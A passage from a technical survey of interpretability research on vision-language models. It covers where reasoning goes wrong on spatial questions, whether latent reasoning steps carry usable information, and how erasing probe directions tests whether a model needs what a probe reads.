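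Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, looked for the sentence where the reasoning goes wrong in fifteen open models and six closed ones. The questions had two options and asked, for example, which of two overlapping shapes was in front. To see which answer a model favoured, Zhang stopped the reasoning after a sentence, added "Answer: (" and compared the probabilities of the two option letters. The added text makes a letter the natural next token, which avoids the mismatch that Li and colleagues found.

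Reasoning changed the accuracy of eight models by −9.2 to +2.5 points, and six became significantly worse. To test whether the extra length caused the loss, Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, followed by a new turn in the conversation. Accuracy then stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The content of the reasoning must therefore account for most of the loss. Much of the loss came from one set of scenes in which the front shape is also drawn larger. Without that set, three of the eight models became significantly worse and one became better.

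The favoured answer often changed at a single sentence, which Zhang calls the commit sentence. After it, the probability of the correct option falls below one half and stays there. Two or three sentences earlier, that probability averaged 0.73. In seven models, between 69 and 89 percent of commit sentences stated a spatial relation. On the scenes with the larger front shape, two AI judges found that 88 percent of the statements they could assess contradicted the picture. In reasoning that led to correct answers, 9 percent of spatial statements at similar positions contradicted it.

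### A probe on the word that states the relation

Zhang then tested whether the true relation is readable when a model writes a false one. A simple probe would be misleading, because the hidden state at the word "front" encodes that word, which usually agrees with the true relation. Zhang therefore trained probes within groups of runs that made the same written claim, which was true in some runs and false in others, so the probes could not rely on the word itself. At layer 20, they still identified the true depth order with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models, averaged over the two possible orders.

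The model's internal state when it makes the same false claim therefore differs depending on what the picture shows. This is stronger evidence than a high probe score at the end of the question, because it comes from the point where the text goes wrong. But the state at that point can still draw on the image, so the probe may be detecting visual features that the model never turned into a judgment about depth. Moving the states along the probe's direction produced no net gain in accuracy.

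Zhang also sorted 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly and wrong after reasoning:

- 57 percent ended with a false relation in the text.
- 24 percent ended with a true relation, from which the model drew the wrong answer.
- 20 percent stated no relation.

The second kind occurs mostly when the question reverses the wording. After correctly writing that F is in front of K, models were wrong on 29.5 percent of questions like "Is K behind F?", compared with 2.4 percent of questions that repeated the written relation. The share of each kind varies greatly between models. False relations account for 96 percent of the losses in Qwen3-VL-8B, while 61 percent of those in Molmo-7B-D follow a true relation.

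With two options, a correct direct answer may be a guess, so the models may not have seen the relation correctly in all these cases, although the study's title suggests they did. On a set of scenes that balances the size and height of the shapes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right only 52 percent of the time when it answered directly. Reasoning turned 226 of its right answers wrong and 235 of its wrong answers right, which is what random changes would produce. Qwen3-VL-32B is a much better example because it was right 96 percent of the time when it answered directly. Reasoning turned 150 of its right answers wrong and 54 of its wrong answers right. Of the 150 answers that became wrong, 145 came with a stated relation, and in every one of those the relation stated at the end was false.

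### Changing the picture but not the text

After a model has written a relation, its answer may depend on the text, the picture or both. Zhang tested this by keeping a model's own reasoning, without its conclusion, and replacing the picture with one in which the correct answer is the opposite. The measure is

image effect = P(A | original picture) − P(A | replaced picture)

where A is the correct answer for the original picture. The effect is 100 points if the answer always follows the picture and 0 if the picture makes no difference.

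| Pictures | Direct answers | Own reasoning kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shapes, range over seven models | 3.0 to 76.5 | 2.0 to 8.9 |
| Photographs and their mirror images, average | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Objects pasted onto photographs, average | 20.5 | 3.0 |

A model that follows its own text is not necessarily making a mistake, since reasoning would be useless if it ignored its earlier steps. But the models followed false statements as much as true ones. In the test with mirrored photographs, the models had written 125 false relations about the original pictures, and the picture did not change the answer in any of these cases. The size of the effect also depends on how much of the conclusion Zhang removed. Under the strictest rule, the image effect for Qwen3-VL-32B on overlapping shapes rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points, still far below the 92.8 points for its direct answers.

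On a harder set of overlapping shapes, the six closed models fell into two groups. With their reasoning fixed, the image effect was 74 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 90 for GPT-6-Astra and 92 for Gemini-4-Argon, but only 1 to 4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Hidden reasoning may explain the difference. Zhang had switched it off in the second group, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra usually reasoned again before they answered. Gemini-4-Argon does not report whether it did. But on an easier set, GPT-6-Astra followed the new picture in all 59 pairs for which it used no hidden reasoning, which suggests that hidden reasoning is not the whole explanation. However, Zhang did not control when the model reasoned in that test.

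Claude Opus 5.5 also did not necessarily correct its mistakes when it rechecked the picture. In 17 cases, it had written a false relation about the original picture. The image effect in these cases was −53 points, meaning it gave the correct answer for the original picture more often when it saw the other picture. Zhang concludes that it detected the change of picture but did not correct its earlier error.

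A small training experiment shows that an open model can learn to recheck the picture. Zhang kept Qwen3-VL-8B's earlier reasoning fixed and trained the model on computer-generated scenes alone to choose the answer that matched the picture. The image effect on mirrored photographs rose from 1.3 to more than 90 points. Before training, the model hardly used the picture at the answer step, though the picture was already available there in a form the model could learn to use.

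### What each design rules out

A high probe score on its own is compatible with nearly all the explanations in this table. The designs narrow them down in different ways:

| Design | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe where the model gives its answer | No information about the relation reaches that position | The model cannot use the form in which the information arrives |
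| Training only the last layers, or only the earlier ones | If only the earlier ones help, the last step alone is at fault | The earlier layers take in the picture badly, or pass it on badly |
| Probe trained on right answers and tested on wrong ones | The probe reads the answer that the model is about to give | The model applies the spatial words differently from the labels |
| Neutral text in place of the reasoning | Length or format causes the loss | Any part of what the model writes causes it |
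| New picture with the reasoning kept fixed | If the answer stays the same, it still depends mainly on the picture | The text was false because of poor perception, or for another reason |

In the mug-and-book study, researchers could combine the third and fifth designs by training the late probe on scenes where the model names the correct side and testing it on scenes where the model names the wrong one. They could then group the model's wrong answers by what it had already written in its reasoning. If the probe decodes "left" after the model has written "right", they could next mirror the picture and see whether the answer changes.

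## Probing reasoning steps that are vectors and not words

When a model writes "the mug is on the right", researchers can check the sentence against the picture. Some models reason partly or wholly in latent steps, which produce no sentence to check. Probes are one of the few ways to find out what such a step contains.

### How a latent step works

In a latent step, the model takes its last hidden state as its next input instead of turning it into a word first. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this roughly as

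hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the prompt, F is the transformer, and hₜ is the last-layer hidden state at the newest position. The function g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a small learned mapping. After a set number of latent steps, the model goes back to writing words. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, notes that a vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a word commits the model to one.

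Coconut and CODI are two well-known methods for text. Coconut starts from a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages. CODI trains one network both as a teacher that writes out its steps and as a student that takes latent steps. An extra training loss pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer toward the teacher's.

Latent steps are convenient to probe. Their number is usually fixed, so step 3 in one run lines up with step 3 in another. They also contain no words for the model to copy, which rules out one reason a probe might score well at late steps. The model can still attend to the prompt or the image, which could also raise the score.

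### Arithmetic in six latent steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used CODI to train a small transformer with three layers on arithmetic modulo 50, where only the remainder after division by 50 counts. The model receives the numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and computes

s₁ = x₁, s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1, s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For 4, 9 and 12, s₂ is 37. The answer, s₃, is 45, the remainder when 445 is divided by the modulus. The model takes six latent steps between an opening and a closing marker, then answers. If the model computes the answer step by step, s₂ should appear in the latent steps before the answer.

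Liang and Pan trained linear probes at every position and at four depths, using only problems the model solved. Guessing would give 2 percent accuracy. The probes could read s₂ from the opening marker after the second layer, and at all six latent steps with accuracy close to 100 percent. They could hardly read x₃ during the latent steps, but they reached about 85 percent accuracy at the position where the model answers. The model apparently computes s₂ first and brings in x₃ at the end.

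Only 2,401 different pairs of x₁ and x₂ are possible, and Liang and Pan do not mention keeping test pairs out of the training set, so the probes may have memorised some values of s₂. A second method, the logit lens, avoids this problem because it needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, and it gave s₂ an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the latent steps.

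The probes are about equally accurate at all six steps, but the steps differ in how much they influence the answer. Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and replaced the state at one position in the first problem with the state from the second. They also blocked the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps or the two markers except one.

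| Position | Answer switches to the second problem's | Accuracy when the answer can draw on this position alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |

Replacing step 6 never switches the answer, although a probe reads s₂ there almost perfectly. By then the answer position can get s₂ from earlier steps, which the replacement does not change. The last column shows that step 6 still helps somewhat when no other position is available, since blocking every position cuts accuracy to 3.8 percent. The opening marker shows the opposite pattern, because replacing its state changes the latent steps that the model computes from it, but the answer position cannot get s₂ from the marker directly.

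In a spatial task, a probe can also read information that has little influence on the model's performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that repeatedly updates its latent states to solve mazes, Sudoku and abstract puzzles. Linear probes could read many task properties, including some that were present in the earliest states because they came straight from the input. Removing the directions that the probes used affected performance about as little as removing random ones.

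### Longer chains

With three operations, the model usually forms both intermediate values in order. With four or more, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, can be read reliably. Liang and Pan saw this even with 31 operations, and varying the number of latent steps between 1 and 20 made little difference.

A probe for an early value fails here, but not necessarily because the model lost it. Arithmetic modulo 50 often makes early values irrelevant. Multiplying by 10, for instance, turns all 50 possible values into just five, because 10 × 3, 10 × 8 and 10 × 13 all leave the remainder 30. Only multipliers that share no factor with 50 keep all the values distinct, and just 20 of the 49 possible multipliers do. In a long chain, the average number of operations after the last one that merges values is therefore

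(20/49) / (1 − 20/49) = 20/29 ≈ 0.69

The answer depends mostly on the last few numbers and a rough summary of everything before them.

Modulo a prime such as 41, no multiplication merges values, so the result depends on every earlier step. The model's accuracy over chains of all lengths was 44 percent modulo 50 but only 9 percent modulo 41, where the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A model that wrote out its steps got 100 percent in both cases. The explanation fits other moduli only loosely. Accuracy was 91 percent modulo 48 but 17 percent modulo 46, although half of all multipliers merge values modulo 46 too.

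Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary rules for moving between 50 states. Movement on a grid is one example. Different starting points lead to different squares after "go two squares left", as long as no wall is in the way, but they can lead to the same square after "go left until you reach a wall". After the second instruction, a probe may fail to find the earlier column because the model no longer needs it.

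### Latent steps meant to hold pictures

A sentence such as "the mug is left of the book" omits the distance between the two objects, their sizes and their outlines. Visual latent reasoning is meant to keep such details. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a form in which the model produces an opening marker, a fixed number of vectors, a closing marker and then the answer. Each vector can depend on the image, the question and the vectors before it.

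Training usually relies on a helper picture, often an enlarged part of the original. An image encoder turns the helper picture into target vectors z*, and the model learns to produce vectors ẑ close to them:

loss = next-word loss + γ × average distance between ẑₖ and z*ₖ

The number γ sets the weight given to the match. In Monet, one of these methods, the targets come from the hidden states of a teacher model that receives the helper pictures as input.

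In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what Monet's latent vectors contain. They ran the model on questions about small details in large photographs and saved its latent vectors. They then wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about other properties of the objects in the same regions, and gave the model the saved vectors in place of the image. The model scored below a baseline that guessed from the question text alone. With the image, it answered 23 of the 30 correctly, so the questions were answerable.

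This test differs from a linear probe because the model itself has to read the vectors, in a situation that did not occur in its training. A probe trained on the same vectors might do better. There are also only 30 new questions, and they are about properties that the original question did not require. The result shows that the model could not reuse its latent vectors as a substitute for the picture, but the vectors may still contain some of the picture's information.

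Li and colleagues also found that latent vectors from different pictures point in almost the same direction, and become more alike with each step. That does not make them empty either. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part of length c that all pictures share and a part of length 1 that is particular to the picture and at right angles to everything else. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

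c² / (c² + 1)

With c = 7 this is 0.98. A linear probe can still succeed despite this apparent near-total collapse, because the shared part adds the same amount to every score and the probe's offset can cancel it. The probe's success depends on what the small remaining part contains.

### Models that ignore their latent steps

Replacing the vectors is a more direct way to test whether they matter. Li and colleagues did this with Mirage, another visual method, on a planning task in which the model has to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Mirage solved 77.0 percent of the problems with its own latent vectors and 76.2 percent with random noise of the same average and spread in their place.

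In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) extended the test to four methods. They replaced each model's vectors with zeros, noise, or vectors from part of an unrelated picture, or closed the latent block as soon as it opened. On two benchmarks of visual detail and spatial judgment, each model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these changes.

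They also supplied the target vectors, computed from the correct helper pictures. The following accuracies are for VisCoT, a dataset that three of the four models had trained on, with LanteRn and Monet in their versions after reinforcement learning:

| Latent vectors | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From an unrelated picture | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
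| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| From the correct helper picture | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

With about 300 questions, differences of two or three points mean little. The correct latent vectors did not clearly help, which suggests that poor vectors were not the only problem. Some replacements do cause large drops. Replacing the vectors with zeros cut an earlier version of Monet from 76 to 41 percent, but leaving them out gave 78 percent, so the zeros probably disrupted the model rather than depriving it of information.

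Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. When the helper picture is a crop of the original, it contains nothing new, so the model doesn't need to learn to use the latent vectors. To check this, they trained a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of latent vectors. It reached 79 percent, the same as a version with the correct vectors.

They then masked the relevant part of the picture but kept the helper picture, so that the latent vectors carried information the input lacked. The retrained model got 75 percent right with the correct vectors and 59 to 61 percent with uninformative ones. The method can therefore produce a model that uses its latent steps, though this case is artificial because the picture alone no longer contains the answer.

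A task with Tetris-like shapes avoids that problem. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation, and has to choose which of four pictures shows a third shape turned the same way. The helper picture demonstrates the rotation. These are the results on 400 test problems, where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Latent vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the correct helper picture | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
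| From a random helper picture | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| None, in a model trained with placeholders | 34% |

The model had learned to use latent vectors but could not produce good ones. A probe might easily find the rotation in the correct vectors, but only a probe on the model's own vectors would show whether the model had worked it out. Researchers studying latent reasoning should therefore always train and test probes on vectors the model generated itself.

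### Contents, markers and format

Latent steps may improve accuracy even if their contents are unimportant. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated a latent block into its vectors, the markers around them, and its format (the block's presence, position and length). They tested two versions each of ILVR, Monet and their own method, MVH. To favour useful contents, they trained MVH's vectors on summaries of the whole picture and of the regions relevant to the question.

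Replacing the vectors but keeping the markers changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Guo and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with its latent block but not without it. In most tests, MVH and ILVR still answered 78 to 100 percent of these questions correctly when the markers had nothing between them. Monet depended less on its markers. The version trained with reinforcement learning answered 61 or 62 percent correctly on the two benchmarks with more than a handful of such questions.

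In the first versions of MVH and ILVR, setting the markers to zero lowered accuracy by 59 and 65 points respectively, and the models got stuck opening one latent block after another. These results show that the markers control when latent reasoning starts and stops. The drops do not measure how much latent reasoning helps, because a model stuck in a loop cannot give an answer.

Guo and colleagues also gave MVH its saved latent vectors without the image, much as Li and colleagues did with Monet, but asked the original questions. Accuracy was 84.5 percent with the image, 22.8 percent without it, and 27.6 percent with the vectors alone. The vectors therefore recovered

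(27.6 − 22.8) / (84.5 − 22.8) = 7.8 percent

of the gap. With 58 questions, the 95 percent range runs from −15 to 29 percent, so the vectors may have contributed nothing or more than a quarter.

In another test, they inserted latent vectors from one question into a run on another. The model gave the first question's answer in 5.3 to 12.7 percent of cases, which they compare with 25 percent for guessing among four options. That comparison is misleading because a model that ignores the swap will mostly keep answering its own question correctly. If it is right 67 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it will give any particular wrong answer in about 33/3 = 11 percent of cases. The observed rates are close to or below this, so the swap still gives no sign that the vectors carry an answer from one question to another.

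During the latent steps, however, MVH and ILVR concentrate their attention on fewer parts of the image than they do while answering. *GeoAnchor* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model for three-dimensional scenes. Each of several latent tokens attends to the region of its own target object, which the paper takes as a sign that the tokens encode separate spatial facts. Attention is weak evidence for this, because Guo and colleagues' models also attended to the image selectively but hardly depended on the resulting vectors. The steps may still help by giving the model more computation before it answers.

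### Latent steps trained to show where the model looks

The most promising case for readable spatial steps is RIS, which Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*. They broke 96,000 questions about photographs into two to four steps each and labelled every step with a box around the relevant region and a short description. The model first learned to write these steps and then replaced them one at a time with latent steps, up to a fixed total of five.

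Two small decoders read the latent states during training. One predicts the coordinates of the box, and the other predicts a vector that stands for the description. Their errors are part of the model's own loss:

loss = answer loss + λ₁ × box error + λ₂ × description error

In the last phase, Cui and colleagues gradually blocked the answer from attending to the image and the question, until all information had to pass through the latent steps. They lifted the block for testing.

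RIS scored 83.8 percent on V*, the benchmark of small details also used in the Monet test. The model it started from scored 76.7 percent, and the same model trained on the written steps scored 78.3 percent. In the examples Cui and colleagues show, the boxes decoded from successive latent steps move from one relevant object to the next. RIS's latent vectors also differ much more between pictures than those of LVR and Monet.

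The box decoder resembles a probe, but a probe is applied to a frozen model, whereas here training changed the model until the decoder could recover boxes from it. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026), which builds on this kind of supervision, describes its extra labels as a constraint on what can be recovered from the latent states. If the decoder works on new pictures, the model has learned to find the relevant regions and encode them, but its answer may not depend on those boxes.

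Suppose a latent state has two parts, u and v. The box decoder reads only u, and the answer depends only on v. Training can then reduce the box error to zero by writing the coordinates into u, and reduce the answer loss by improving v. The decoded boxes would be perfect, but changing the coordinates in u would never change an answer. ILVR comes close to this in practice. Its first version learned to match image features directly, and Guo and colleagues found that its latent vectors stayed closer to those features than any other model's did in their comparison. Yet replacing the vectors changed accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

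The block on attention gives RIS one advantage over ILVR. While the block is complete, the model can answer only from what the latent steps contain, much as in Viveiros and colleagues' masked training. Removing the block from training lowered accuracy more than any other change Cui and colleagues tried, and made the latent vectors much more alike. RIS therefore plausibly uses its latent steps, but the block does not force it to use the boxes in particular. Training without the box labels also lowered accuracy, so the labels helped the model learn, but they could have done so by improving its vision in general.

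The CODI model is an intermediate case. No loss required its latent steps to encode s₂, but the same network, acting as the teacher, had learned to write s₂ out. Liang and Pan found that on long chains, the last intermediate value usually stayed readable when they removed only the loss that pulls the student toward the teacher, but was no longer readable when they also removed the teacher's written steps. Training on written steps can thus make latent steps readable even without a decoder.

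A probe on RIS would be more informative if it tested for something outside the training labels. On average, 2.67 of the five latent steps have a box and a description, and the others are trained only through the answer. Researchers could freeze the model and train a linear probe on the unlabelled steps to predict whether the mug is left of the book. They could also replace the latent vectors with those from the mirrored picture, while keeping the original image, and see whether the model's answer changes. Cui and colleagues report no such replacement test.

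## Deleting what the probe reads to test whether the model needs it

RIS's decoder can read a box from a latent state even if the model's answer never depends on that box. Any probe has this weakness, because the layers after the probed state don't affect its score. Researchers can test whether those layers depend on the information the probe reads by deleting it from the hidden state, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer gets worse.

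### Three meanings of "use"

Researchers who write that a model uses a spatial relation may mean any of three things:

- The state carries the relation: a probe can predict it from the state.
- The output depends on the relation: changing only what the state encodes about it changes the model's output scores.
- The model needs the relation in that state: without it, correct answers become wrong.

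Suppose the correct word leads the wrong one by 3 in the model's output scores, with 1 coming from the last token's state and 2 from the question's tokens. Deleting the relation from the last token's state cuts the lead to 2, which lowers the correct word's probability from 95 to 88 percent. The output therefore depends on that state, but the model doesn't need it to answer correctly. If later layers didn't use the state, the lead would stay at 3 however well a probe could read the relation there.

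In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a model's states represent a property. The information criterion corresponds to the first of the claims above. The use criterion covers the other two, and tests them by deleting information about the property from the model's states. The deletion must make every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in an expected way, the model uses the information.

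In one of Harding's examples, a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the model uses whether the subject is singular or plural to choose the verb, deleting that information should bring both words to about 50 percent. If it switches to "was" instead, the deletion has damaged something else. Similarly, deleting the information about which side the mug is on should make "left" and "right" about equally likely, not make the model answer "above".

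The third criterion is misrepresentation. A state misrepresents the mug's side if correcting what it encodes improves the answer. If the model answers wrongly but every plausible probe reads the true side from the state, there is nothing to correct, so misrepresentation in that state cannot explain the error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, but this is not a problem in a probing study, where researchers are interested in one kind of question.

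### Facts a model carries without needing them

A state may contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never access. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such a case on purpose. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences, and compared the results with those for networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. Guessing would give 50 percent. These are the scores for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence:

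| Word vectors at the start of training | Past tense only | Mixed tenses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Random | 63.1% | 63.8% |

The probe scored almost the same whether or not tense varied in training. Much of its score came from the pretrained word vectors, but it did better than chance even without them. A network that keeps enough of a sentence's words to compare it with another sentence presumably also keeps some signs of tense.

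In a simpler task, the network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it well above chance. When they made the network's states smaller, it solved the task as well as before, but the "c" became harder to detect. A vision-language model with thousands of numbers in each state has plenty of room to encode relations irrelevant to the question.

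How easily a probe can read a property is sometimes related to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions followed a property more closely when it was easy to extract, as measured by a short description length. A high probe score may therefore be evidence that the model uses the property, but only an intervention can test whether it does.

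### Deleting one direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction that a linear probe uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

where w · h measures how far h lies along w. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then w · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new state has no component along w, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The same holds for every other state, so the probe now gives all scenes the same score.

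Researchers often run the model with this change and treat a large loss of accuracy as evidence that it needs the fact, and no loss as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a two-number example that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 and the state holds it twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first number, deleting its direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without any loss. The model's accuracy falls sharply if later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second, even though the state still carries the label in both cases.

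To see whether this happens in practice, Jiang trained four-layer networks with 128 numbers per state on three tasks that require keeping track of something:

- parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an odd number of 1s;
- the order of three items after a series of rearrangements;
- how many brackets are open at each point in a string.

The networks were transformers, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs. After deleting each probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed states. Over all networks and training runs, 58 of 60 new probes came within 0.02 of the original score. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and in the last layer of Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. On the bracket task, the transformer lost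 close to a third of its own accuracy after the deletion, although a new probe could still read the number of open brackets as well as before.

Any study that deletes a probe's direction should include this refit. In the earlier experiment on latent steps in mazes and Sudoku, for example, removing the probes' directions did about as little harm as removing random ones. If new probes trained after the removal can still read those properties, this result doesn't show that the model can do without them.

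Deleting a single direction can also have little effect because the states barely vary along it. Researchers often rescale each number in the state before training a probe, and converting the probe's direction back to the original scale can give most of the weight to numbers that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba on parity, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Deleting many directions from the same model removed most of its ability to do the task.

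### Deleting until no linear probe works

Erasure means changing the states so that no probe of a given kind can still read the fact. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, which does this for linear probes. A probe's nullspace contains all the states that its weights map to zero. The method trains a probe, projects the states onto its nullspace, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating strongly male-associated words from strongly female-associated ones fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds.

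Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of use. They erased one grammatical property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT still predicted the word at each position. In the main version, BERT could see the word, so it was right 94 percent of the time before any erasure. As a control, they deleted equally many random directions. The percentages in brackets are what a probe would score by always choosing the most common label:

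| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
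| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that how well a probe reads a property does not indicate how important that property is to the model. The rank correlation between the two was only about 0.09 across six properties. With so few properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so the data do not rule out a strong relationship.

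The damage also rises in the same order as the number of deleted directions. BERT's states have 768 numbers, so erasing dependencies left only 30 directions for everything else. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to compare how important the properties are. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because deleting them removed little. Probes could read them well, but BERT's last layer did not need them.

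### A more precise eraser

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. They compared iterative projection with mean projection, which computes the average state for each label and deletes the directions in which these averages differ. By the theorem on equal averages discussed earlier, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess on those states, as measured by its loss. These are BERT's word accuracies, starting again from 94 percent:

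| Erased property | Iterative projection | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three grammatical properties, iterative projection did less damage than deleting random directions, so its large losses don't show whether BERT uses those properties. Mean projection removed at most 45 directions and always did more damage than the random control. BERT therefore uses all three properties, but much less than the original study suggested. Erasing dependencies lowers performance by about 15 points with mean projection and about 7 with LEACE, another precise eraser, compared with 87 in the original study. The estimates from these two erasers still differ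 by a factor of about two.

For a relation with two values, such as "left" and "right", mean projection deletes only one direction. This is consistent with Jiang's result because the deleted direction differs from the probe's. In the example h = (y, y), the average states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference lies along (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes both copies of y. A trained probe may put most of its weight on whichever copy is less noisy, so deleting its direction can leave the other copy behind. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection protects word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and changes the similarities between words less.

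### Erasure in models that track a running state

Jiang used iterative projection, with random deletions of the same size as a control. The measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the deletion removes:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and rearrangements, deleting only the probe's direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9 percent. Erasure lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions lowered it by at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that most of the models' task performance depends on representations that had looked inert. The contrast may be less sharp, because an appendix reports losses of 19 and 32 percent from deleting a single direction in two of the parity models, which is inconsistent with the 4.9 percent maximum.

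The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, lost 0.46 on average, but the loss varied widely between training runs. In one run, erasing the parity required removing 23 directions. A new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model's performance did not drop. A probe could read the parity from that layer before erasure, but the model did not need it there.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of the 768 directions in one layer:

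| Model | Probe before | Probe after | Loss from erasure | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

Random damage does not explain losses this large. But the erasure was often incomplete, as with Mamba's 0.635, and only 4 of 16 runs across both pretrained models and two tasks reduced the probe to chance. Parity has two labels, so mean projection would need to delete only one direction. Repeating the test with mean projection would show how much of the loss comes from deleting parity and how much from deleting the other directions along with it.

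The method worked less well on the bracket task. For Pythia, deleting 256 random directions caused a loss of 0.418, compared with 0.918 for erasure. In the small transformer, the difference was clear only after a smaller deletion. Deleting 32 of its 128 directions caused a loss of 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones. Deletions have to be small relative to the state, or deleting random directions does as much damage as deleting the probe's.

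These results show that deleting one direction is an unreliable test and that a better test can reverse the conclusion. But all the models are small, and their tasks use symbols in fixed formats, without pictures or written reasoning, so the results do not show that large vision-language models need the spatial relations that probes find in them.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

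Researchers who can afford to test only one layer usually choose the one with the highest probe score. Jiang found that this is not where a deletion does most damage. On the bracket task, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Layers | Best probe score | Largest loss from deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 11 | layer 7 (30 points) |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | layer 23 | layer 19 (46 points) |
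| Pythia-410M | 24 | layer 22 | layer 9 (21 points) |

At layer 23 of Mamba, where the probe was 99 percent accurate, the deletion cost less than one point.

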